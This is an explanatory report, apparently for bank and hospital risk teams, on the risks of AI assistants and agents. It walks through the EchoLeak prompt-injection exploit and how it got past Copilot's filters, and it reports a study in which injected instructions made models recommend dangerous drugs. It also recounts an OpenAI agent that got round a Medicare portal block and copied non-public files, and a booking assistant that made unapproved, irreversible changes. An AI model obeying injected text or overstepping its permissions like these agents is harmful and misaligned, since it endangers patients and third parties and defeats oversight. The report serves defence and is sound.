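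The experiment shows that training does not reliably protect people from bad advice. It can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because every group used it. The AI in the experiment was wrong in half of all cases. Real tools may be wrong much less often, which would make the total harm on a ward smaller than in the experiment. But the frequent errors may also have made some doctors more cautious.

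Showing doctors how reliable the AI's advice is may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second randomised trial, in which 72 doctors again received wrong advice in three of six cases. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

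Explanations of the AI's reasoning have done less well. In an earlier experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who saw systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Testing human review

A risk team can run a version of the Pakistani experiment on its own reviewers by mixing known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. Old cases with known answers are safest, because a missed error can't reach a patient or a customer. The team can then use the measured catch rate in place of the usual assumption that review works. If a bank's AI misreads 2% of 10,000 loan documents a month and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 40 misread documents still get through.

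The test needs enough errors to estimate the reviewers' catch rate precisely. If they catch 24 out of 30, the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 71% to 87%.

A high catch rate may only mean that the planted errors were too obvious. The team should base them on mistakes the AI has made and plant them infrequently, since reviewers who notice a test will look harder than usual. It should also count how many correct outputs reviewers reject, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

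The reviewer's final action is what counts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee radiologists. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainee had classified the scan correctly, the trainee still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A test that measured only the classification would have recorded these cases as successes.

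Override rates, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, are easier to collect because most systems can log them. But a low rate may mean either that the model is good or that nobody is paying attention. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers override 2% of its outputs, they might be catching every error, or they might be missing every error and overriding correct outputs.

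A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are vigilant either. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. They went against correct AI advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases, and they correctly overrode wrong advice in only about 5%. Roughly three-quarters of their decisions against the AI were therefore mistakes.

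*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that good overrides can be told from bad ones. Once the right answer is known, the hospital can count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they changed a wrong decision to a correct one. This takes longer because the clinician has to record a decision before seeing the AI's result, so a hospital might do it for a sample of cases.

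Review times can reveal when someone has approved a case without reading it, such as a ten-page credit file approved in five seconds. But a short review may also mean that an expert had an easy case, and a long one may mean that the reviewer took a break with the file open. More time doesn't guarantee better work either. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced endoscopists spent longer inspecting the bowel when the AI was on, but did not find more polyps. Review times are most useful for choosing where to plant errors, for example among the fastest approvals or in the last hour of a shift.

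### Drills without the AI

None of these tests shows whether staff can work without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. They cite no trial showing that such practice preserves skill, so a hospital that adopts it should measure whether it does.

In a timed drill, the team switches off the AI for a shift and records accuracy, time per case and the backlog at the end. A small drill will reveal only large failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and another 820 done without it afterwards. One endoscopist's drill can't provide that many, so the hospital has to pool results across the department over months. It also needs to measure performance before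 introducing the AI, because it can't collect that baseline later.

Live drills with the AI turned off can harm patients if the doctor misses something the AI would have found. Recorded videos avoid this risk, but they test only whether endoscopists notice a polyp on the screen, not whether they can steer the camera to it. A hospital could use videos for frequent practice and save live drills for procedures where the AI's benefit is small or uncertain.

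A drill on a quiet afternoon can also hide a shortage of staff. If a breast-screening department used AI to cut its reading work by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, and then reduced its staff to match, each remaining radiologist would have almost 80% more to read when the AI failed. Even if they were as skilled as ever, they could fall behind within hours. The drill should therefore use a normal day's workload and only the staff who would be on duty. It should also last long enough to show how the backlog grows, because a supplier's outage may last for days and a hospital, unlike some industrial plants, has no automatic failsafe that can read the scans.

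## Hidden instructions in emails and patient records: the EchoLeak flaw and medical experiments

The doctors in the Pakistani experiment got bad advice because the researchers had put errors into it. An outsider can also make a working assistant give bad advice through prompt injection, which means putting an instruction in an email or referral letter that the assistant will later read.

### One stream of text

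Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise referral letters. Software combines the developer's instruction ("summarise this letter for the ward doctor"), any question the doctor has typed, and the letter into a single text, called the prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the text before it. Nothing in this process reliably separates the instruction from the letter. The model usually summarises the letter because its training made a summary the likely continuation. If the letter includes a sentence worded as an instruction, following that sentence may become the likely continuation.

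Security teams often compare this with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A poorly written program inserts whatever a visitor types into a web form directly into a command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL may be able to read or change the whole database. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains.

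David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Developers can label text as data or train a model to prioritise their instructions, but the model still processes everything as one sequence. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises organisations to limit the damage it can do. A language model may be unsuitable if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

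### How an email could make Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can draw on emails, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches what that employee is allowed to open and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, possibly including text from a stranger's email.

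In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security showed that such an email could make Copilot disclose confidential information. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack, which ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions that look like ordinary business text.
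2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, and the search puts the email and internal files into the same prompt.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image link, with confidential details in the link's address.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically, and that request carries the details to the attacker.

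EchoLeak is called a zero-click flaw because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though the attacker must wait until the employee asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The employee would then have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image, that didn't mention the email.

Microsoft already had safeguards against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. The researchers got past all of them. Defenders can learn the most from how the browser rule failed. One of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that could itself fetch content from elsewhere, and a list of approved addresses doesn't block other destinations if a service on it can reach them.

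Microsoft deployed a full fix on its servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that there was no evidence of malicious exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from an AI product in commercial use, but the only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration.

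A year later, in June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a related flaw called SearchLeak, which The Next Web describes as three linked bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have exposed an employee's emails, calendar and files. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* classifies the flaw as command injection and records it as fully mitigated, again with no action needed from customers. A bank that uses Copilot therefore depends on Microsoft to fix such flaws, and may not hear of one until after the fix.

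### Injected instructions in medical advice

EchoLeak exposed information. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether injected instructions could also make a model recommend harmful treatment. They wrote 12 conversations between a patient and a model and ran each one three times on three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They did this with and without an injected instruction, for 108 conversations of each kind. The researchers injected the instruction when the patient asked for treatment, then checked what the model recommended.

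The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations (94%). Without it, the models made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the harmful advice every time, and Claude did so in 30 of 36 conversations. In 75 of the 108 conversations (69%), the model was still making the harmful recommendation two turns later, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe.

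Some of the advice, such as red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure, was harmful mainly because it could delay proper treatment. Other advice was more dangerous, including ginseng for a patient with rectal bleeding and the opioid oxycodone for a cough. The worst included the painkiller meperidine for a patient on an antidepressant that makes it toxic, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. To get the most dangerous recommendations, the researchers backed the instruction with invented studies or guidelines. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

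Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 attacks (91.7%) in the most harmful category, but they list five scenarios in that category, which would make 45 attacks. They seem to have swapped this result with the one for the next most harmful category, 42 of 45 (93.3%), though the success rate is above 90% either way.

In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide case on three larger models. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger models were clearly not immune, but five runs are too few to give a precise rate, since even five successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 50%.

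The experiment simulated an attacker who alters the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension could, but didn't test text hidden in a patient's record. A model is supposed to act on the user's message, so an instruction placed there is probably more effective than the same words in a referral letter. No clinician checked the advice, so the results are more relevant to a chatbot for patients than to a tool for doctors.

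An attacker can hide text in many parts of a patient record. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists invisible characters, images and metadata (the descriptive information stored with a file) among them. Referring clinics send letters and scans, and patients may send messages or upload documents. A hospital should treat anyone who can add to the record as a possible source of instructions.

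### Results for 2026 models

Some of the models Lee and colleagues tested were already old in 2025, and developers have since made progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports tests of several developers' models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the results of one benchmark, which gave the attacker up to 15 attempts.

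| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Prompt injections succeeded almost two-thirds less often against Opus 5 than against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5. The choice of model can change the risk tenfold, but a hospital or bank that buys a finished assistant may have no say in which model it contains. The comparison comes from the developer of the top four models, so independent confirmation would be useful. The security firm Gray Swan supplied the test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

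An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with a single attempt, but attackers can send many emails. If an attacker sent 1,000 emails to a bank and each had a 0.2% chance of working, two would succeed on average.

The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. But real attackers keep adjusting an attack until it works, and they can study the defences that a published test has covered, so their attacks aren't a random sample.

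Earlier results show that the success of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a late-2025 test in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200.

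These tests differ too much from the July benchmark to measure the year's progress exactly. But they show that a buyer can ask for the attack success rate in the setting where the assistant will work, after many attempts and with the supplier's safeguards switched on.

### A data breach in a bank, a patient-safety event in a hospital

Suppose a bank and a hospital use the same AI assistant, and it follows instructions in documents from outside. At the bank, a stranger's email makes the assistant send out a customer's loan file. The security team handles this as a breach of confidentiality. At the hospital, text in a referral letter makes the assistant recommend a dangerous drug. No data has leaked, and the patient-safety team may be the first to hear of the incident, as a medication error.

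Security teams commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy an attack is with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, or critical, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores reflect a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component.

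Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5, while another security organisation scored it at 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026). Microsoft still labelled the flaw critical on its separate severity scale. Security organisations can disagree about how serious a flaw is even when they use the same formula.

The five doctors who rated the scenarios for Lee and colleagues used a clinical scale with different criteria: the likely consequences for the patient, whether the harm could be reversed, and whether regulators warn against the treatment. The table applies both this scale and CVSS to three results of one flaw. The CVSS scores assume that every attack is as easy to carry out as EchoLeak was in the US rating, and that it causes a high loss of either confidentiality or integrity. The CVSS formula weights those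 two losses equally.

| What the injected text makes the assistant do | CVSS score | Clinical harm level |
|---|---|---|
| Send a confidential file to an outsider | 7.5 | Outside the scale, which covers only treatment advice |
| Recommend ginseng for high blood pressure | 7.5 | Moderate |
| Recommend thalidomide in pregnancy | 7.5 | Extremely high |

A hospital may need both scales for the same assistant. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a poorly secured model that could reveal which patients have HIV. If the security and patient-safety teams don't share reports or a joint severity rating, the security team might close the case once the supplier fixes the flaw, without anyone checking which patients had already received altered advice. The patient-safety team might record the bad recommendation as an ordinary model error and never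 look for an attacker.

### Keeping outside text apart

A developer can mark outside text so that the model is less likely to obey instructions in it. Microsoft (2025) uses a version of this called Spotlighting. The model can still follow hidden instructions in marked text, so a stricter option is to keep outside text out of the prompt. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches let organisations restrict Copilot's use of external communications. A bank might accept that restriction for questions about internal files, but a hospital can't exclude referral letters from a tool it bought to summarise them.

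Separation also doesn't protect against false information. A study described in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* tested 20 models, partly with real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. The false recommendation doesn't have to instruct the model to do anything, so even a model that ignores all instructions in a document could repeat it in a summary.

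Another approach is to limit what the assistant can access while it handles outside text. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open a bank's loan files, because the stranger can't. Strictly applied, this rule would have prevented EchoLeak, but it would also prevent useful work, such as comparing a supplier's email with the bank's copy of the contract. It also wouldn't protect a summary of a referral letter, because the attacker can distort the summary without access to any other file.

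### Blocking the way out

Blocking outbound channels stops an assistant from sending information outside even if it follows an attacker's instructions. For example, the software could refuse to load any outside image or link in an answer. Because the block is ordinary code with fixed rules, an attacker can't get round it by rewording the email. But it has to cover every route, including approved services that can forward a request. Microsoft says its own blocking covers known methods of getting data out, so undiscovered methods could still work.

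This may be the most valuable defence for a bank worried about confidentiality. It protects a hospital much less against harmful advice, because a recommendation of thalidomide only has to get from the assistant to the doctor's screen.

### Filtering

Input filters try to spot hostile text before the model reads it. They help against familiar attacks, but the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like normal business correspondence. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Filters also block genuine messages. If a filter wrongly stopped 1% of the 10,000 outside emails a bank received in a day, staff would have to release 100 by hand.

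The February results for Claude Opus 4.6 give some idea of how much a supplier's safeguards help. The safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts on the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is a real improvement, but a persistent attacker would still succeed more often than not.

Filters can check the answer instead. Lee and colleagues doubt that this works well for medical advice, because an injected recommendation can look like a normal one. A hospital can still catch the clearest cases with fixed rules, such as blocking any recommendation of thalidomide for a patient recorded as pregnant. A rule that blocks every unhelpful suggestion of ginseng would be much harder to write.

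### Human approval

Requiring a person's approval works best when the assistant has to stop before a distinct action, such as sending an email. EchoLeak involved no such pause, because the software sent the data while displaying the answer to the employee's question. Asking for approval before loading outside content would have created a pause, but frequent requests could cause the same fatigue as frequent alerts.

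When the AI gives advice, the doctor who reads it must approve or reject it. The Pakistani experiment showed how often trained doctors accept wrong recommendations, and invented studies would make such recommendations harder to reject. The screen should at least list the documents behind each answer, so that a doctor can see when a drug recommendation came from an outside letter. The software should compile that list from its own record of what it retrieved, because an attacker can instruct the model to leave a source out, as the researchers did with EchoLeak.

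### Testing and logging

Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in outside content, will happen and to design systems that contain it. Organisations can test their systems by planting harmless instructions. A hospital could add a sentence to a fictitious referral letter asking the AI to include a code word in its summary, then count how often the word appears. If it never appears in 300 varied tests, the true rate for that type of instruction is probably below 1%. A skilled attacker would write something more persuasive, so passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The hospital should repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model.

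The test should also cover what happens after the model follows a hidden instruction. At a bank, testers could put a made-up account number in a file and check whether it can reach an outside address. At a hospital, they could check whether a dangerous recommendation ends up in a prescription.

Once a system is live, David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, and investigating failed attempts to use its tools. Attackers usually need several tries, so failures can give early warning. If a hospital finds a malicious letter, it can also use the logs to identify every summary that drew on it and contact the doctors who read them. The logs would contain patient or customer data, so they need the same protection as the original records.

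## An AI agent in a Medicare portal: access, detection and notification

An AI agent can do something nobody approved even when no attacker has given it hidden instructions. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running for its own purposes opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The site belongs to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The site publishes statistics such as billing rates and the cost and use of medicines.

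### What happened

OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One agent, assigned to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. The portal blocked its request, but the agent got around the block and copied both public and non-public files.

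The fullest record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The table gives the main events in Australian time and draws mostly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent opens the non-public files | 0 |
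| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |
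| 24 September | The government makes the incident public | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access happened on 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. That was the date in the United States when the agent opened the files, but it was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's notice came 83 days later if both dates are in Australian time. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days because it mixes the two time zones.

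Services Australia did not detect the incident, which OpenAI found while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government later published the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the public still doesn't know why those systems missed it.

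OpenAI sent its notice to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff check that inbox once a day, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The email described a "security vulnerability", so it may have looked like a routine tip-off, even though someone else's software had already gained access.

OpenAI apologised in late September. In early October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. The state's premier said that access involved a research database at the state's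 crime statistics office.

### What is established and what is disputed

OpenAI and the government agree that the agent opened non-public files without permission. Both also report no evidence that it reached patient records. The portal held aggregated statistics, which makes this easier to believe, but the government has not published the forensic work that would confirm it.

Reports differ on what the agent did elsewhere. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, says the agent gained access to data from Services Australia and three other systems. According to BOL News, officials described the activity on the other three sites as authorised access to public information. Both reports may describe the same events, since reading a public web page also counts as accessing the site.

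It is also uncertain whether the agent broke the law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it broke no current law, while Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, says this is unclear. Head Topics also reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of a prosecution is little evidence of whether there was an offence.

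Albanese called the incident unacceptable but said its consequences for privacy were minor. The files were not very sensitive, but OpenAI had not chosen them for that reason. The same behaviour could do much more damage on a system holding personal records, and Services Australia holds data on 27.5 million people.

### An intrusion without an intruder

The incident doesn't fit the list of threats in an ordinary security review. The agent did what an intruder does, but OpenAI says it didn't intend this, and nothing published suggests a criminal motive. Services Australia had not bought or deployed the agent, had no contract with OpenAI covering the agent's work, and had no control over its settings. A hospital that banned AI from its own wards could still have an incident of this kind.

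Incident categories often require the team to know the motive. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency's notifiable breaches from "malicious or criminal actions" rose from 7 in 2022–23 to 82 in 2024–25. In most of these, impostors had tricked customers into giving away their sign-in details. The Medicare incident resembles an attack in its method but an accident in its intent. If a form offers only "attack", "staff error" and "system fault", the team has to guess which one applies.

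One solution is to record the event, the actor and the motive separately. The team could enter "unauthorised access" on the first day, add "AI agent run by another company" once it had identified the actor, and leave the motive blank. It could then start containing the damage without waiting to learn whether anyone meant to cause it.

Accountability within an organisation can have the same gap. In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to make one named executive accountable for the risks from both malicious actors' use of AI and the organisation's own use of it. The Medicare incident fell into neither category, so a risk team could add other organisations' agents to that executive's remit. In August, the Australian government published a Gradient Institute study of the wider risks when agents interact across organisations, according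 to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, also depends heavily on the company that runs the agent. A website's logs can show which requests arrived and from which addresses, but not what task the agent had or why it took each step. OpenAI held that information. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Outsiders largely have to trust that finding because they can't search the logs themselves.

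A victim can at least keep its own logs of the access. Services Australia confirmed the flaw 88 days after the access took place. By then, an organisation that deleted its web logs after 30 or 60 days would have had no record to compare with OpenAI's account, and one that kept them for 90 days would have had two days left before they were deleted.

### Who has to tell the victim

AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Data-breach rules may not require disclosure either, because they usually apply to personal information and the agent appears to have taken none. iTnews describes possible new powers for Services Australia to make third parties quickly disclose breaches they suffer involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. Those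 powers might not cover this incident, because OpenAI caused a breach rather than suffering one, and no report says that identifiers were involved.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. The recommendation on reporting only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although some headlines announced compulsory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. A duty still seems likely, because the government plans AI safety legislation and a regulator, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome compulsory reporting.

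A notification deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had written within 48 hours of recording the incident, Services Australia would have learned of it about 27 days sooner, but still 56 days after the access. Only better detection could have reduced the first 54 days. A deadline that runs from discovery might give companies a reason not to look hard for incidents. The government expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly, which would weaken that incentive.

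The review also asked officials to study the option of creating an offence of failing to prevent harm. As UA.News describes it, a developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Prosecutors would apparently not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, so the offence would suit a case like this one.

A parliamentary committee went further in October and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Victims would then depend less on a company's willingness to report on itself.

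A bank or hospital can improve how it handles incoming security reports without waiting for legislation. It can publish a security contact that someone monitors at weekends, and tell staff that any report of access that has already happened must be escalated the day it arrives. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the report reached Services Australia's inbox.

### Agents an organisation runs itself

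An organisation has far more control over its own agents. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations on how to use that control. It sorts the risks into five classes and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Class of risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
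|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses, then alters contracts and approves payments under the agent's name. |
| Design and configuration | Developers connect or set up the system insecurely | A customer-support agent goes on using permissions from start-up. An attacker who controls an outside scheduling component exploits them to reach accounts, billing and refunds. |
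| Behaviour | An agent acts in an unexpected or harmful way | An insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up the firewall logs" too. It deletes them because its permissions allow it. |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until they strain the system. They accept one another's false outputs, and one selects a harmful tool that compromises another agent. |
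| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Their scattered logs don't reveal which of them made the error. |

All five scenarios are invented, and four involve an attacker or a harmful tool, neither of which was present in the Medicare incident. A closer match is a shorter example the agencies give under behaviour, in which an agent whose goal is to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Achieving a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose is called specification gaming.

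A small real case followed in August. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised an ABC News report about an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system so it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency linked the case to specification gaming. As in the Medicare incident, the agent affected people who had never agreed to deal with it.

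### Limiting and tracing what an agent does

If a hospital's agent for finding patients earlier appointments behaved like the gym assistant, it might take one patient off a waiting list to make room for another. The agencies recommend several controls that would make this less likely or easier to trace.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The appointment agent needs to see free slots and book one for its current patient, but not to cancel other people's bookings or read their clinical notes. If its account can't remove anyone from a waiting list, the hospital doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid doing so. The agencies also want software to check permissions at every request, because those granted when the agent starts up may be out of date an hour later.

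Narrow permissions make an agent less convenient, and staff may be tempted to widen them whenever it gets stuck. The agencies' purchasing agent had broad access because its owner wanted to reduce friction. Narrow permissions also work only if the system enforces them. Nobody had given OpenAI's agent permission to open the non-public Medicare files, but the portal failed to block it.

Software proves its identity with a credential, such as a key or token, and the agencies advise using credentials that expire when the job is complete. A stolen token that expires after ten minutes can be used for at most ten minutes, while a stolen permanent password works until somebody changes it. Expiry does little to stop an agent from misbehaving during its job, since it can cancel an appointment in seconds.

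Each agent should also have its own identity and keys. The organisation should keep a register of agents and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it. If the appointment agent uses a clerk's account to cancel a booking, the log will show that the clerk cancelled it. If five agents share an account, the hospital can't tell which of them acted, and it can't block one without blocking the other four.

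Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need it. The hospital could let the agent fill an empty slot without approval, because a clerk can release the slot again. It could require approval before the agent displaces a patient, because someone else may have taken the patient's place before anyone notices. If the agent made 400 changes a day and 20 of them would displace someone, a clerk could review those 20 carefully. A clerk who had to approve all 400 would probably stop paying attention, as happens with too many sepsis alerts.

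Logs should let an investigator trace an action back to an agent and from there to a person. For each change, the hospital could record:

- the time, the agent's identity and the tool it used
- the clerk who set the task, and the clerk's instruction
- what the agent changed, and who approved it

If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the clerk's name and the record of the handover have to go with it. Otherwise the second agent's actions can't be traced back to the clerk. The agencies advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. They admit that agents' logs can become so long and repetitive that the useful entries are hard to find.

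The clerk named in the log may not be at fault, because they asked the agent to find an earlier appointment, not to remove another patient. The hospital therefore also needs to name whoever is accountable for the permissions that let the agent remove the patient.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They argue that agents may behave differently when tested, that existing tests only partly reflect real use, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Security tools and standards for agents are also immature. Until these improve, the agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that organisations first ask whether they could drop a repetitive task altogether.

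The case for wider use is strongest where speed matters. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics. A bank that takes a day to approve each fix may want an agent that can apply fixes by itself, even though the bank's systems are not low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accepts that AI can significantly improve cyber defence, but it insists on human oversight and warns that excessive access and automated actions without safeguards can open new routes for attackers.

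A strict reading of the advice would also exclude most uses in a hospital. Even the appointment agent handles sensitive information, because a booking at a cancer clinic reveals something about the patient's health. The agencies don't seem to expect this reading everywhere, since they describe approval rules for high-stakes actions and recommend giving agents more access in stages. Neither would be necessary if agents only did low-risk tasks.

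Financial firms already use agents more widely than a first reading of the advice suggests, though very few in the British survey gave them broad autonomy. This indicates that firms find supervised agents useful, but not that unsupervised agents are safe.

A task's name is a poor guide to its risk. The assistant booking a gym class took away another customer's place in the queue, though most people would call that task low-risk. A risk team can instead assess the worst an agent could do with its access. An appointment agent that can only fill empty slots might double-book a clinic or waste a slot, but one that can also cancel bookings could delay someone's cancer treatment.

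## AI in industrial control systems: the joint guidance of December 2025

AI with too much access can delay a patient's treatment when it handles appointments, but in a waterworks it can burst a water main, possibly before anyone has looked at a screen. The computers that control physical equipment, known as operational technology (OT), range from the small controller beside a pump to the systems behind the control-room screens.

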